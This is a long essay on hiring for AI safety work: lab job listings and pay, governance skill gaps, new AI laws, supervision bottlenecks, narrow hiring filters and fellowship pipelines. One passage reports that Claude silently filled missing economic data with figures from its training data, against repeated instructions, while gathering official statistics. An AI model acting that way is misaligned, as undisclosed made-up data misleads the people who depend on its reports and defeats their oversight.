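For this job, Anthropic requires deep expertise in weapons systems and experience at a place such as a military research laboratory or a weapons company. It prefers an understanding of machine learning but doesn't require it. Anthropic seems to believe that a weapons expert can learn enough about language models, but that a machine learning expert would take too long to learn about weapons.

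Anthropic wanted even more subject knowledge for its *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* role, which involves designing evaluations and threat models. One copy of the advertisement, Anthropic's *Policy Manager*, lists a doctorate in chemistry or a related field and at least five to eight years in chemical weapons or explosives defence. Few people can have that background, and most of them presumably work for governments or defence contractors. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had a similar job.

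### Law, audit and public explanation

Legal research jobs are also hard to fill. Anthropic's *Member of Staff, AI & Rule of Law* role is in the Anthropic Institute, a part of the company that studies how its systems affect the economy and democratic institutions. The work includes testing whether models respect due process, finding places where AI could weaken courts, elections or legislatures, and identifying unsettled questions of liability. Anthropic asks for an expert on AI who is also an expert on law, government, political science or public policy.

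Read literally, that rules out nearly everyone, but the formal minimum is looser. Applicants need a record of rigorous public work and either a doctoral-level degree in law, political science or a related field, or extensive government leadership experience. Experience combining legal or political theory with new technology is preferred but not required. A constitutional lawyer who has taught herself a good deal about AI could plausibly apply.

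Anthropic has also advertised for a research engineer on rule of law, a job listed on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. Pairing an engineer with a lawyer is one way around the shortage of people with both kinds of expertise. It works only if each knows enough about the other's field to notice a mistake, but that takes much less knowledge than being an expert in both.

The audit job described earlier combines skills that are found together far more often. Anthropic wants several years of programme management and several years of running external security audits, plus enough technical knowledge to judge whether a system's report is complete. The auditor must also persuade colleagues to deliver evidence on time without authority over them. Audit firms and cloud companies train people to do this work, and Anthropic says candidates don't need experience in the AI industry. There is little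 reason to think these skills are scarce, although good auditors may be.

Public explanation is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems* role involves taking each system card from first draft to publication and deciding which details matter, which caveats to stress and where the evidence is too weak. OpenAI asks for exceptional writing, quick learning and heavy use of AI tools. It doesn't require a minimum number of years of experience or a background in AI safety, so a good science journalist might qualify.

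The difficulty may come from the editor's position inside the company. The editor has to win researchers' trust while noticing what their explanations leave out. The editor also has to be candid about remaining uncertainty while working with the legal, communications and product marketing teams, and OpenAI lists the job under marketing. Being able to tell a senior researcher, shortly before a launch, that a reassuring paragraph is overstated is a rarer skill than writing clearly about a technical subject.

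| Role | Advertised pay | Main requirements | Preferred, or not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, nuclear enforcement analyst | $245,000–285,000 | Relevant degree or work; platform enforcement | Expertise in nuclear defence preferred |
| Anthropic, chemical and explosives enforcement analyst | $245,000–285,000 | Relevant degree or work; platform enforcement | Expertise in chemical defence preferred |
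| Anthropic, cyber enforcement analyst | $285,000–330,000 | Cybersecurity; enforcement at volume; data analysis | Experience of language models preferred |
| Anthropic, conventional weapons policy manager | $245,000–285,000 | Weapons expertise; policy writing; weapons law | Machine learning preferred |
| Anthropic, chemical weapons policy manager | $245,000–285,000 | Doctorate; 5–8+ years in the field | – |
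| Anthropic, rule of law | $295,000–345,000 | Doctoral-level degree or government leadership; public work | Work on emerging technology preferred |
| Anthropic, security audit | $255,000–270,000 | Programme management; external audits | AI experience not needed |
| OpenAI, safety transparency editor | $220,000–245,000 plus equity | Technical writing and editorial judgment | – |

These salaries are a poor guide to which skills are scarce. The chemical weapons manager needs a doctorate and years of experience in a tiny field, but has the same pay range as the chemical enforcement analyst. The cyber analyst's range starts where that range ends. Cybersecurity specialists probably have many more private employers to choose from, and Anthropic has to match what those employers pay.

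Technical research jobs also seem to pay better than jobs that call for legal or weapons expertise. The range for the rule-of-law engineer is $320,000 to $485,000, with a maximum $140,000 higher than for the lawyer or political scientist working on the same subject. Axios reports a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for an OpenAI researcher on biological and chemical risks. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* role, now closed, offered less, at $207,000 to $295,000 plus equity, for work on how models should behave in areas such as catastrophic risk and teenage safety. Differences in seniority may explain some of these gaps.

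### What employers say is missing

In interviews, MATS Research found that the main gap among governance candidates was policy knowledge combined with direct experience of government. Only a few of the interviews were about governance, and those covered employers of all kinds, so the finding may describe think tanks better than labs.

Employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't know which government agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, what regulatory tools are available or how officials actually make policy. Candidates can learn some of this from a textbook, but reading is much less useful for learning when to raise an issue, whom to approach or how to get a document through a bureaucracy. A researcher who doesn't know these things might send an excellent proposal to an office that has no power to act on it, or send it a month after the important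 decision.

Employers also wanted people who can explain technical matters plainly. Governance staff spend much of their time doing this in meetings, memos, briefs and reports. An official may have ten minutes to learn whether a model's result on a biology test is alarming. The adviser has to leave out most of the method without misrepresenting how certain the result is. Technical training doesn't teach this, and academic writing may teach the opposite habit.

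The remaining shortage is of people who can work across political divides. Successful policy staff build relationships with people who disagree with them, accept partial wins and tolerate frustrating processes. Employers thought these social skills separated people who succeed in policy from equally analytical people who struggle. The skills may be especially hard for people who entered the field out of alarm about AI, because those who think the stakes are enormous may find it difficult to settle for part of what they want.

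A lab's lobbyists presumably need all of this. The enforcement, audit and editing jobs mostly require the ability to explain things plainly, and the labs don't ask for government experience in any of those listings. The shortage MATS describes therefore probably affects only some of the labs' governance jobs.

Heads of AI safety organisations told 80,000 Hours in a survey that they had trouble finding great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI.

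A chief of staff helps a leader run an organisation by coordinating teams, following up on decisions and dealing with whatever nobody else is handling. 80,000 Hours calls these skills organisation-building. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* offers an explanation for the shortage of such people, based largely on interviews and unpublished data. Employers want senior operations staff who are both experienced and mission-aligned, meaning that they understand the risks of AI and care about reducing them. According to the review, the market mostly offers "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". The shortage may affect large labs less than small nonprofits, because the labs can hire experienced managers from other technology companies and have more people to teach them about safety.

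The finding about policy experience is slightly puzzling, because the same respondents indicated that one to three years of it is enough, which should make the shortage fairly easy to fix. They seem to have defined experience more broadly than MATS's interviewees did, counting wide reading, following legislation, responding to public consultations and legal work. A person could do all of that without ever working in government. Perhaps many people have a little policy experience but few of them know anything about AI, in which case the shortage is again of people with both.

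80,000 Hours doesn't explain why employers want Mandarin speakers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists China's AI industry among the areas where policy work needs specialists, and someone who can't read Chinese has to rely on what others choose to translate. The demand could come mainly from think tanks, and in the listings described here, no lab asks for Mandarin.

### Location, citizenship and clearance

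The demand for European citizens probably has more to do with passports and geography than with skill. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that people working on European Union policy will usually have to be based in Brussels, and people working on US federal policy will have to spend a lot of time in Washington. A European citizen can generally move to Brussels without a work visa, while an American with the same knowledge may need an employer to sponsor one.

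The labs' location requirements vary and exclude some good candidates, though far fewer than the requirements for expertise do. Anthropic's *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026) role is only in Washington, and the rule-of-law post is only in San Francisco. For its *Research Counsel* role, a legal job that pays $265,000 to $335,000, Anthropic prefers people who can come to the San Francisco or New York office three days a week. The conventional weapons manager can work remotely but must travel. Most Anthropic staff need to be in an office at least a quarter of the time.

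Citizenship and security clearance (government permission to see secret information) matter most in public institutions. Some government jobs also require a degree in law or policy. Anthropic's listings for the conventional weapons manager and the three enforcement analysts mention neither citizenship nor clearance, and the company says it sponsors visas, though not for every role or candidate.

Even so, security clearance may indirectly limit the pool of candidates. Anthropic wants a conventional weapons manager who has worked somewhere like a military laboratory or an arms company, and such employers often hire only citizens who can pass a security check. A foreign engineer could meet every requirement in the advertisement, but would probably have had to gain the experience in another country's defence industry. People with the experience may also face lasting restrictions on what they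 can discuss or publish, making it hard to show a new employer how good they are.

### Laws that create work

New laws are adding to the demand for people who can connect technical work with legal duties. The main American example is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which California enacted in September 2025. It requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing the risks of their models, according to the legislative digest on CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* page.

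Each of those verbs involves a different kind of work. Policy staff and lawyers can write a framework, but engineers and programme managers have to make the company follow it, and somebody has to check that the published version matches practice. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). A lab therefore needs someone who can decide whether a technical failure meets the legal definition of an incident and, if it does, report it. Violations carry civil penalties, as noted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

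New York's equivalent is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals an earlier version and has separate sections on transparency, reporting, disclosure by large developers and the power of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to make further rules.

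New York's law shouldn't double a lab's compliance work. New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster. But New York will have its own channel for incident reports, and its new office could write rules that California doesn't have. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Even where the duties are similar, a lab needs someone to keep track of the differences.

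In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Commission was due to gain powers to enforce those duties in August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models commit to writing a safety framework, assessing severe risks and reporting serious incidents. They also commit to forming evaluation teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. The companies that signed have therefore formally committed to finding both kinds of expertise, although no single team member needs to have both.

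The number of jobs these laws have created is hard to estimate. Labs published system cards and safety policies before the laws existed, and OpenAI doesn't mention SB 53 in its advertisement for an editor. Anthropic describes its compliance team as serving "regulatory, customer, and voluntary obligations", and much of the audit job consists of certifications that business customers expect. The laws probably make this work harder to cut and mistakes in it more serious, even where they didn't create the job.

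Future demand for this expertise depends on politics. California has passed a law for voluntary audits by government-approved organisations, with approval criteria due by May 2027. Another law creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires labs to be audited. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory independent checks and on auditors based inside the labs. Compulsory audits would increase demand at both the labs and the audit organisations, which would compete for many of the same people.

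Federal politicians could push in the other direction. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The US Department of Justice also has a task force that targets California's AI laws, among others, according to Moses. A lab may reasonably hesitate to build a large permanent team around rules that could disappear. Ziosi and colleagues expect California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad (*Trust but Verify*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

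### How little is known about governance hiring

Published evidence is much thinner on governance hiring than on technical hiring. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expresses less certainty about governance than about any other part of the field, and the most comprehensive post it found, by Sam Clarke, dates from 2023. At that time, labs, think tanks and nonprofits wanted researchers who could develop a valuable research agenda, and some teams at labs wanted people to help put policies into practice.

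Newer data suggest that employers need experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy knowledge. This fits the job advertisements well, but the data are unpublished, so outsiders can't check who supplied them or how many of the employers were labs. A shortage of lobbyists would also be weak evidence of a shortage of compliance staff or legal researchers.

The pool for some of this work does seem tiny. Moses repeats an estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time staff work on AI safety in California state legislation. The estimate leaves out people who could do this work but don't, who may include plenty of lawyers and legislative staff in Sacramento who have never considered it. Clarke's post is little help here either, because it came out two years before California enacted SB 53.

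## The view that experienced people are too few, and the reply that employers search too narrowly

The argument that AI safety is short of experienced people centers on training. People learn research taste, or how to get a memo through a ministry, mainly by working beside someone who already has the skill, so a field with few such people can train newcomers only slowly, however many apply. Critics reply that plenty of experienced people work outside the field, and that employers miss them by looking mostly among people they already know.

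### The supervision bottleneck

MATS Research's interviewees made the strongest case for scarcity. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. A large grant doesn't solve this, because it doesn't immediately give an organisation more supervisors. The organisation can't take on people who need much help, so it looks for researchers who can choose their own direction and contribute almost at once. Most of those researchers became independent through years of supervised work, so newcomers need experience to get the jobs that would provide it.

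Employers also have little incentive to break this cycle, because an organisation that spends two years training a researcher bears the whole cost and can then lose the researcher to a lab that pays more. Every employer would benefit if the others trained more juniors.

BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, heard similar things from a different set of employers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. Hiring managers in research, policy and communications said they struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about the risks of AI. Their organisations had fewer than 50 staff, and the shortage is probably less severe at a large lab, at least for engineering.

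The number of available supervisors limits how many newcomers the field can absorb. As an invented example, suppose the field has 100 senior researchers, each supervising three juniors at a time for two years. Half of the 300 places become free each year, so the field can absorb 150 newcomers a year. In general, the annual intake is the number of supervisors times the number of juniors each one takes, divided by the years of supervision each junior needs.

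| Assumptions (illustrative numbers) | Newcomers absorbed a year |
|---|---|
| 100 seniors, 3 juniors each, 2 years of supervision | 150 |
| 2 juniors each | 100 |
| 5 juniors each | 250 |
| 1 year of supervision | 300 |
| 3 years of supervision | 100 |
| Only 60 of the 100 seniors supervise anyone | 90 |

If employers chose only juniors who needed six months of supervision, the same 100 seniors could take on 600 a year. Being very selective is therefore less wasteful than it looks, since a quick learner frees a place for somebody else. But selectivity helps only if employers can tell in advance who will learn quickly.

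The bottleneck should also ease as juniors become supervisors. Suppose a new group of juniors starts every two years, and one in ten becomes a supervisor at the end of the two years. The original 100 seniors train 300 people, 30 of whom become supervisors, so the next group can have 390 members. After ten years, the field has about 370 supervisors. If people instead need four more years of independent work before supervising, the first new supervisors arrive after six years, and the field has only 190 after ten. Even in the faster scenario, the total never grows if 30 of every 100 supervisors quit during each two-year period.

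So a field can have a severe shortage of supervisors for years even while it trains people well. Whether AI safety is in that position depends on numbers that nobody seems to have published, such as how many people can supervise and how many juniors each takes. Demand for places is easier to estimate. Kairos and Constellation, which run AI safety training programmes, expect research fellowships to produce at least 2,000 fellows in 2026. Giving 2,000 people a year a two-year job on the terms above would require more than 1,300 supervisors.

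### Few openings for beginners

Job advertisements fit the scarcity argument. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 roles that were open on 17 June, taken from the hiring systems of eight organisations. Only 6% of the roles, or about four, were open to people early in their careers. A role counted as early-career if its title contained a word such as "intern" or "junior", or if its description asked for no more than two years' experience. Another 46%, or about 32 roles, had an explicitly senior title such as director or head of department. Only 11 advertisements stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median of those minimums was four.

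The data come directly from employers, unlike the 80,000 Hours job board, where a curator chooses which jobs to include. But eight organisations are a small sample, and three of them, Goodfire (24), the Center for AI Safety (15) and Apollo Research (12), account for 51 of the roles, according to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026). One hiring round at Goodfire could noticeably change the percentages. Redwood Research and GovAI, two well-known employers in the field, are missing because a program can't read their job pages.

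The classification is also rough. Nearly half of the roles have neither an entry-level marker nor a senior title, and some of those might go to a good applicant with a year's experience. "Chief of staff" counts as senior, although at a small nonprofit the job may go to someone in their twenties. But including the senior jobs that employers never advertise would raise the true share of senior hiring. 80,000 Hours had earlier found relatively few very junior or very senior jobs on its own board. Its staff saw somewhat more senior jobs in 2024 than in the first half of 2023.

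None of the 69 roles is at a frontier lab. AIS Hiring Snapshot found almost the same share of early-career jobs on Anthropic's public job board, but most jobs on that board have nothing to do with safety. The comparison shows that Anthropic advertises few junior jobs of any kind. This could be true even if experienced safety researchers were easy to find, because employers may ask for senior people when they can get them.

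### AI tools and the value of experience

Employers mostly expect AI tools to worsen the shortage of experienced people. MATS Research's interviewees thought that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work, and more people with the taste and judgment to direct AI systems. AI tools could in principle ease the shortage, since a junior who can ask a model for help needs less of a supervisor's time.

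Anthropic already seems to be hiring on this basis. Co-founder Jack Clark told Reason that the company is hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". An experienced researcher used to need a large team to run experiments, and Claude now does much of that work. The Decoder reported the interview under the headline *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, which is stronger than Clark's other remarks support. In June 2026, he told the podcast *Odd Lots* that Anthropic was still hiring young people who had grown up with AI tools, though some teams were hiring slightly fewer of them than before. He called the pattern a "barbell", with more hiring of very experienced people at one end and some hiring of beginners at the other, according to The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing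 Research at the AI Frontier*.

Clark's own team on AI and the rule of law is an example. He had planned to hire engineers and then legal scholars, but he now hires only the scholars, because they can get much of their engineering support from Claude. This makes the team easier to staff, but it also removes some engineering jobs in which a junior might have learned about safety.

Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, gave *Odd Lots* a reason for preferring experienced people. He asked Claude to collect economic data on American states from official sources. The model couldn't get figures from before 2019, so it filled the gap with numbers from its training data without telling him, although he had repeatedly told it not to do this. Someone who didn't know roughly what the figures should look like could easily have published them. Anthropic used to ask economists applying for jobs to carry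 out an analysis, but now it increasingly tests whether they can direct a model and spot its mistakes.

Anthropic's engineers reported similar problems. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of idea a talented junior might have, and recognising the danger took experience. But a senior engineer said that the tools made juniors more productive and more willing to take on ambitious projects, and others noticed that juniors came to them with fewer questions. Fewer questions leave a supervisor with time for more juniors, but may also mean that juniors are learning less from their seniors, which the survey couldn't measure.

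The survey is from August 2025, when Claude Opus 4 was among Anthropic's best models. Newer models may no longer make some of the mistakes that only a senior engineer would have caught then. Clark's remarks are more recent, and they are among the few direct statements from a lab about the seniority of the people it hires. They show that Anthropic's demand for experienced people has risen, but they don't by themselves show that the company has trouble finding them.

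Some evidence suggests that the most senior people are scarce. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) observed in June that companies were placing extraordinary value on a tiny number of people who could direct AI research, even as they automated more of it. When one or two of these people join or leave a company, others can follow. But the people in such demand were mostly famous capabilities researchers, and the market for safety staff may work differently.

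### Hiring people whom colleagues know

The way employers choose between applicants helps explain why critics say they search too narrowly. MATS Research found that the strongest signal in technical hiring was having worked directly with the candidate, or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague who had, ahead of credentials, interviews and publications. Ordinary academic references were nearly useless because, as one employer complained, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

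Relying on references from people it knows makes sense for an individual employer. When someone who has supervised twenty safety researchers calls one of them excellent, the employer learns more than it would from a stranger's praise, because it knows how that supervisor usually grades people. But this puts outsiders at a large disadvantage. A woman who has run a 40-person engineering team at a bank may have superb references from people the employer has never heard of. If the employer passes her over for that reason, experienced managers will seem scarcer than they are, even though she applied.

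AI-written applications are pushing at least one lab to search more narrowly. In December 2025, Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewed the head of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team for *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*. Shah said that his team had received a huge number of AI-assisted applications, and that screening them was so painful that it would be a little less likely to make open calls in future. The previous year, the team had put a trap for language models in its application form. Shah guessed that it also caught about 5% of the human applicants, and he doubted he could design a new one that didn't catch many more of them. If a lab stops advertising openly, outsiders without connections may never learn about a job they could do.

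Shah also said that his team mostly wanted people to "do the obvious thing and land it", meaning to get a known safety measure working in a product. The team still valued research taste, but software engineering had become more important than two years before. Many experienced engineers have never worked in AI safety but have spent years getting changes into large products. If his account is right, an open search among them would make more sense than one limited to safety researchers.

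### Mission alignment and context

Employers also narrow the search by requiring mission alignment. Kairos and Constellation reported in April 2026 that research jobs at the organisations they knew often attracted dozens of qualified applicants. Jobs outside research, such as programme manager, often attracted hundreds of applicants, but zero to five of them met the core requirements of strong mission alignment, meaningful knowledge of AI safety and general competence.

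The figures come from Kairos and Constellation's own experience and from contacts they don't name, and the two organisations were about to launch a training programme for these roles. Even so, the figures weaken a simple scarcity argument. For research, where the bottleneck is supposedly worst, employers apparently had dozens of qualified applicants, though these may have been juniors who still needed supervision. For the other jobs, two of the three requirements concern the candidate's relationship with AI safety, so it is unclear how many of the hundreds of applicants would have passed on competence alone.

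Kairos and Constellation defend the requirements. They accept that an experienced accountant, lawyer or personnel manager can usually do the job without knowing the field, but a programme manager at a small organisation makes strategic decisions almost every week. One of the post's writers said that newcomers tend to start with badly mistaken ideas about the field's priorities, and that trying to correct these can take months and often fails.

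A reader who does similar work for a think tank disagreed. The think tank covers dozens of subjects, and the reader thought a really good manager could learn enough about any of them in two or three weeks, whereas learning to manage people and projects takes much longer. The writer conceded that this is truer of bigger organisations, where jobs are more specialised. This matters for frontier labs, which can put an experienced manager in charge of schedules and budgets and leave the strategic decisions to someone else.

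BlueDot Impact's hiring managers took a position between these two. They didn't require years in AI safety, partly because so few people have them, and accepted a strong record in another field. They wanted candidates who could explain in their own words why the work matters, and preferred those whose career choices already reflected it. BlueDot says its free 30-hour course is a strong signal of motivation to employers, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. If 30 hours are enough, lack of context is a weak reason to reject someone with 15 years of relevant experience.

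### Headcount limits

Internal limits on headcount, which a few large organisations mentioned to MATS Research, can also be mistaken for a shortage of senior researchers. If a team could train three juniors but its managers approve only one new post, it will probably hire the most experienced candidate it can find. To outsiders, its advertisement for a senior researcher looks like evidence that seniors are scarce, when the immediate constraint is the budget.

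MATS doesn't identify these organisations or say whether any are frontier labs. Shah told Wiblin that his team was hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI, but he didn't say why. The cause could have been a headcount limit or the team's own choice.

### Experienced people who tried to get in

The most detailed account of what outsiders encounter comes from two professionals who were themselves trying to move into AI safety. In 2026, they interviewed 18 experienced people attempting the same move and seven organisation heads and recruiters. The 18 had worked in fields such as technology, law, government and health care for about 15 years on average, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs.

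One of the 18 people had gone through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included a work trial and two written tests that took eight hours in total, more than this person would have expected for a higher position in another industry. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know what they had submitted earlier. For seven of the 18, continuing no longer seemed sustainable.

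Vague job descriptions made the search harder. Five interviewees described advertisements that bundled several unrelated jobs, apparently because the employer had collected every task that nobody was doing. Four said that the job titles didn't match the terms used in the rest of the economy. A product manager who searches for product management jobs would never see one advertised under an unfamiliar title. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that really tested whether candidates belonged to the AI safety community, such as which events they had attended and whether they used its vocabulary. A civil servant with decades of experience who cares a great deal about AI risk might fail these questions.

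Employers' accounts in the same interviews give the critics less support. One organisation had 670 applications for one post. A recruiter who phoned applicants found that some couldn't talk about the experience on their own CVs. At another organisation, people with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background did very well. Employers therefore have some reason to distrust apparent experience, which is evidently an unreliable guide. Yet one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to advance immediately, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage.

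These interviews show that a group of experienced people found the field very hard to enter, but not how many of them would have done the jobs well. The interviewers shared their subjects' frustrations, and they didn't separate people who had eventually found work from those still looking. Most of the employers were nonprofits, and frontier labs may hire more quickly or professionally. In an earlier round of interviews, an employer described hiring a senior professional with no background in AI safety, who learned enough within weeks and greatly improved the organisation's work. That is encouraging, but employers have less reason to volunteer cases that went badly.

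Managers from other industries might also relieve the supervision bottleneck. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) suggests that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can become excellent research managers, and that somebody who has run a team of 30 or more could help lead a safety organisation even with little direct experience of AI. If such managers took over planning and coaching, and each senior researcher could then guide the scientific work of five juniors instead of three, the field's annual intake in the illustration above would rise from 150 to 250 without adding senior researchers. The suggestion draws mainly on a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS, so it isn't independent of the MATS interviews, but it does mean that one of the main sources for the scarcity argument also thinks part of the solution lies outside the field.

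### What a bad hire costs

Employers' best defence is that a bad hire can do more harm than leaving the job unfilled. In the interviews with career-changers, some people reported an explicit preference for a vacancy over appointing the wrong person. Whether that is sensible depends on how long the job stays empty, how much damage a bad hire does, and how likely an unfamiliar candidate is to be good.

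Suppose an employer is planning for the next two years, and a good employee produces one unit of useful work a month. (These numbers are also invented.) If the employer waits six months for a candidate who is recommended by a trusted colleague and certain to be good, it gets 18 units. If it hires an unfamiliar candidate today and that person is good, it gets 24. If the person is not good, they reduce their colleagues' output by one unit a month and leave after six months, and the employer then spends another six months finding the recommended candidate. It ends up with 12 units of good work minus the 6 units lost, or 6 in total.

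On these numbers, the employer should take the risk if the unfamiliar candidate has more than a two-in-three chance of being good. If a bad hire does three times as much damage, the threshold rises to 80%. If the damage stays at one unit a month but the recommended candidate takes a year to find instead of six months, the threshold falls to 50%. An employer that has had a vacancy open for many months should therefore be more willing to try an outsider than one that expects a known candidate shortly.

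Real employers can't observe these probabilities, which is why some told MATS Research that they wanted short work trials. The damage from a bad hire also varies widely between jobs. A weak researcher who takes one of a supervisor's three places for six months keeps a better one out. A poor head of operations can disrupt everybody's work in a nonprofit with ten staff but would barely affect a lab with thousands. A careless or dishonest security engineer with access to the model weights could do a lab much more harm, so relying heavily on references is easier to justify for that job than for a programme manager's.

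### How much experience is enough

Several heads of AI safety organisations told 80,000 Hours in a survey that a candidate could be ready after one to three years of building a relevant skill set. A BlueDot course or a fellowship could then provide enough knowledge of AI. Talented people might need even less experience. Barnes, who wrote up the results, told job-hunters that they often didn't need ten or more years of experience to make a meaningful contribution.

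The answer may be optimistic because it appeared in a newsletter for job seekers, and it describes what can be enough to get hired rather than what the typical successful candidate has. Still, it comes from people who run the organisations. If they are right, many of the professionals with 15 years of experience have far more than the job requires, and their difficulty must lie elsewhere, perhaps in mission alignment or in having no one to vouch for them.

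The respondents made an exception for technical AI research, the main subject of the MATS interviews, so the two sets of employers may agree more than they seem to. In technical research, there is a good case that experienced people are scarce, because judging whether a junior has picked a worthwhile question takes years of practice that few people outside the field have had. For operations, communications and much policy work, the evidence for scarcity is weaker, and employers' filters probably explain more of the difficulty in hiring.

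Frontier labs may also search less narrowly than the nonprofits that supplied most of this evidence. The labs seldom ask for years of AI safety experience in their job advertisements, so a security engineer with eight years at a bank can meet Anthropic's stated minimum for its risk engineering job. But only Anthropic's recruiters know whether it would interview that engineer without a recommendation from someone it trusts.

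## The view that training programmes prepare people for the wrong jobs

Newcomers with nobody to recommend them usually look for a training programme, where a mentor can get to know their work. AI safety has dozens of these programmes, and most of them train researchers. Critics think this helps explain the unfilled jobs, because employers also want security engineers, managers and people who know government, and the programmes produce few of them. The mismatch is real, but it is less clear whether it causes the labs' hiring problems, since labs can recruit many of these people from other industries.

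### From introductory course to job

*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, by Kairos and Constellation, describes the usual route to a junior research job as BlueDot Impact's introductory course followed by ARENA, SPAR and MATS. BlueDot's course covers the main arguments about AI risk and mostly selects for motivation. ARENA is a bootcamp that teaches the programming researchers need for experiments on models. SPAR participants work on a research project with a mentor, and MATS fellows do the same full-time for 10 to 12 weeks. Most fellows hope to finish with written work they can show employers. Of the early MATS alumni who answered a survey by MATS (2024), 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong.

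Few people go through every stage of training. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a study of more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, found that only about one in eight people had done another fellowship first. The fellowships therefore mostly recruit newcomers, though many may have taken a short course beforehand.

According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, a language model graded the summer 2026 applications for the programme's largest track, empirical research. Research skills made up half of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Technical execution was 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics, so software engineering counted for about a tenth of the total. MATS multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was far from the projects on offer.

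| Applicant (illustrative scores out of 10) | Research × relevance | Machine-learning engineering | Software engineering | Maths | Soft skills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior engineer at a bank | 4 × 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 4.7 |
| Doctoral student in machine learning | 8 × 1.0 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7.1 |

The student is clearly the stronger candidate for a research programme, but a lab that needs someone to build a reliable misuse filter might well prefer the engineer.

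MATS may soon give coding even less weight. In three cohorts, MATS (2026) found that a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings, and it recommends dropping the test or relying on it less. The finding is weaker than it seems, because most fellows had done well on the test to get in, which left little variation in scores to compare with their ratings. Mentors were also rating research rather than production code. All the application data combined explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort, so MATS can't predict very well who will succeed even at research.

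### How many people the programmes train

Kairos and Constellation took their estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026 from a separate analysis, which combined public and private information with extrapolations from data up to late 2024. It covers 20 programmes, ranging from AI Safety Camp to the Anthropic Fellows Program, so a "fellow" may be a student with a part-time project or an engineer who has left a job. Someone who does two programmes in a year may count twice. But the estimate dates from April and could already be too low, because later in the year Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, expected to accept well over 500 people in a single round.

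*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 governance fellowships, with a best guess of several hundred fellows a year. Some of these fellows are also in the larger estimate, which includes policy research programmes such as GovAI's.

Programmes for other kinds of work are much smaller. Kairos and Constellation found seven, with about 300 fellows in total, in journalism, entrepreneurship, American and European policy, communications and student group organising. None is mainly for security specialists or operations staff. The two organisations have since started the Generator Residency for generalists, which had 27 people in its first cohort, according to their *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*.

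Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which draws on its author's unpublished research. Published figures for the two best-known programmes are somewhat higher. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage, and in summer 2026 it made 126 offers to 2,203 applicants (5.7%). SPAR received 6,000 applications for at least 500 places, an acceptance rate above 8%.

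The field turns away fewer people than these rates suggest, because the same people apply to many programmes. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to ten fellowships, and each fellowship takes 30 of them. Every fellowship has an acceptance rate of 3%, but if nobody gets two places, 300 of the 1,000 people (30%) get in somewhere.

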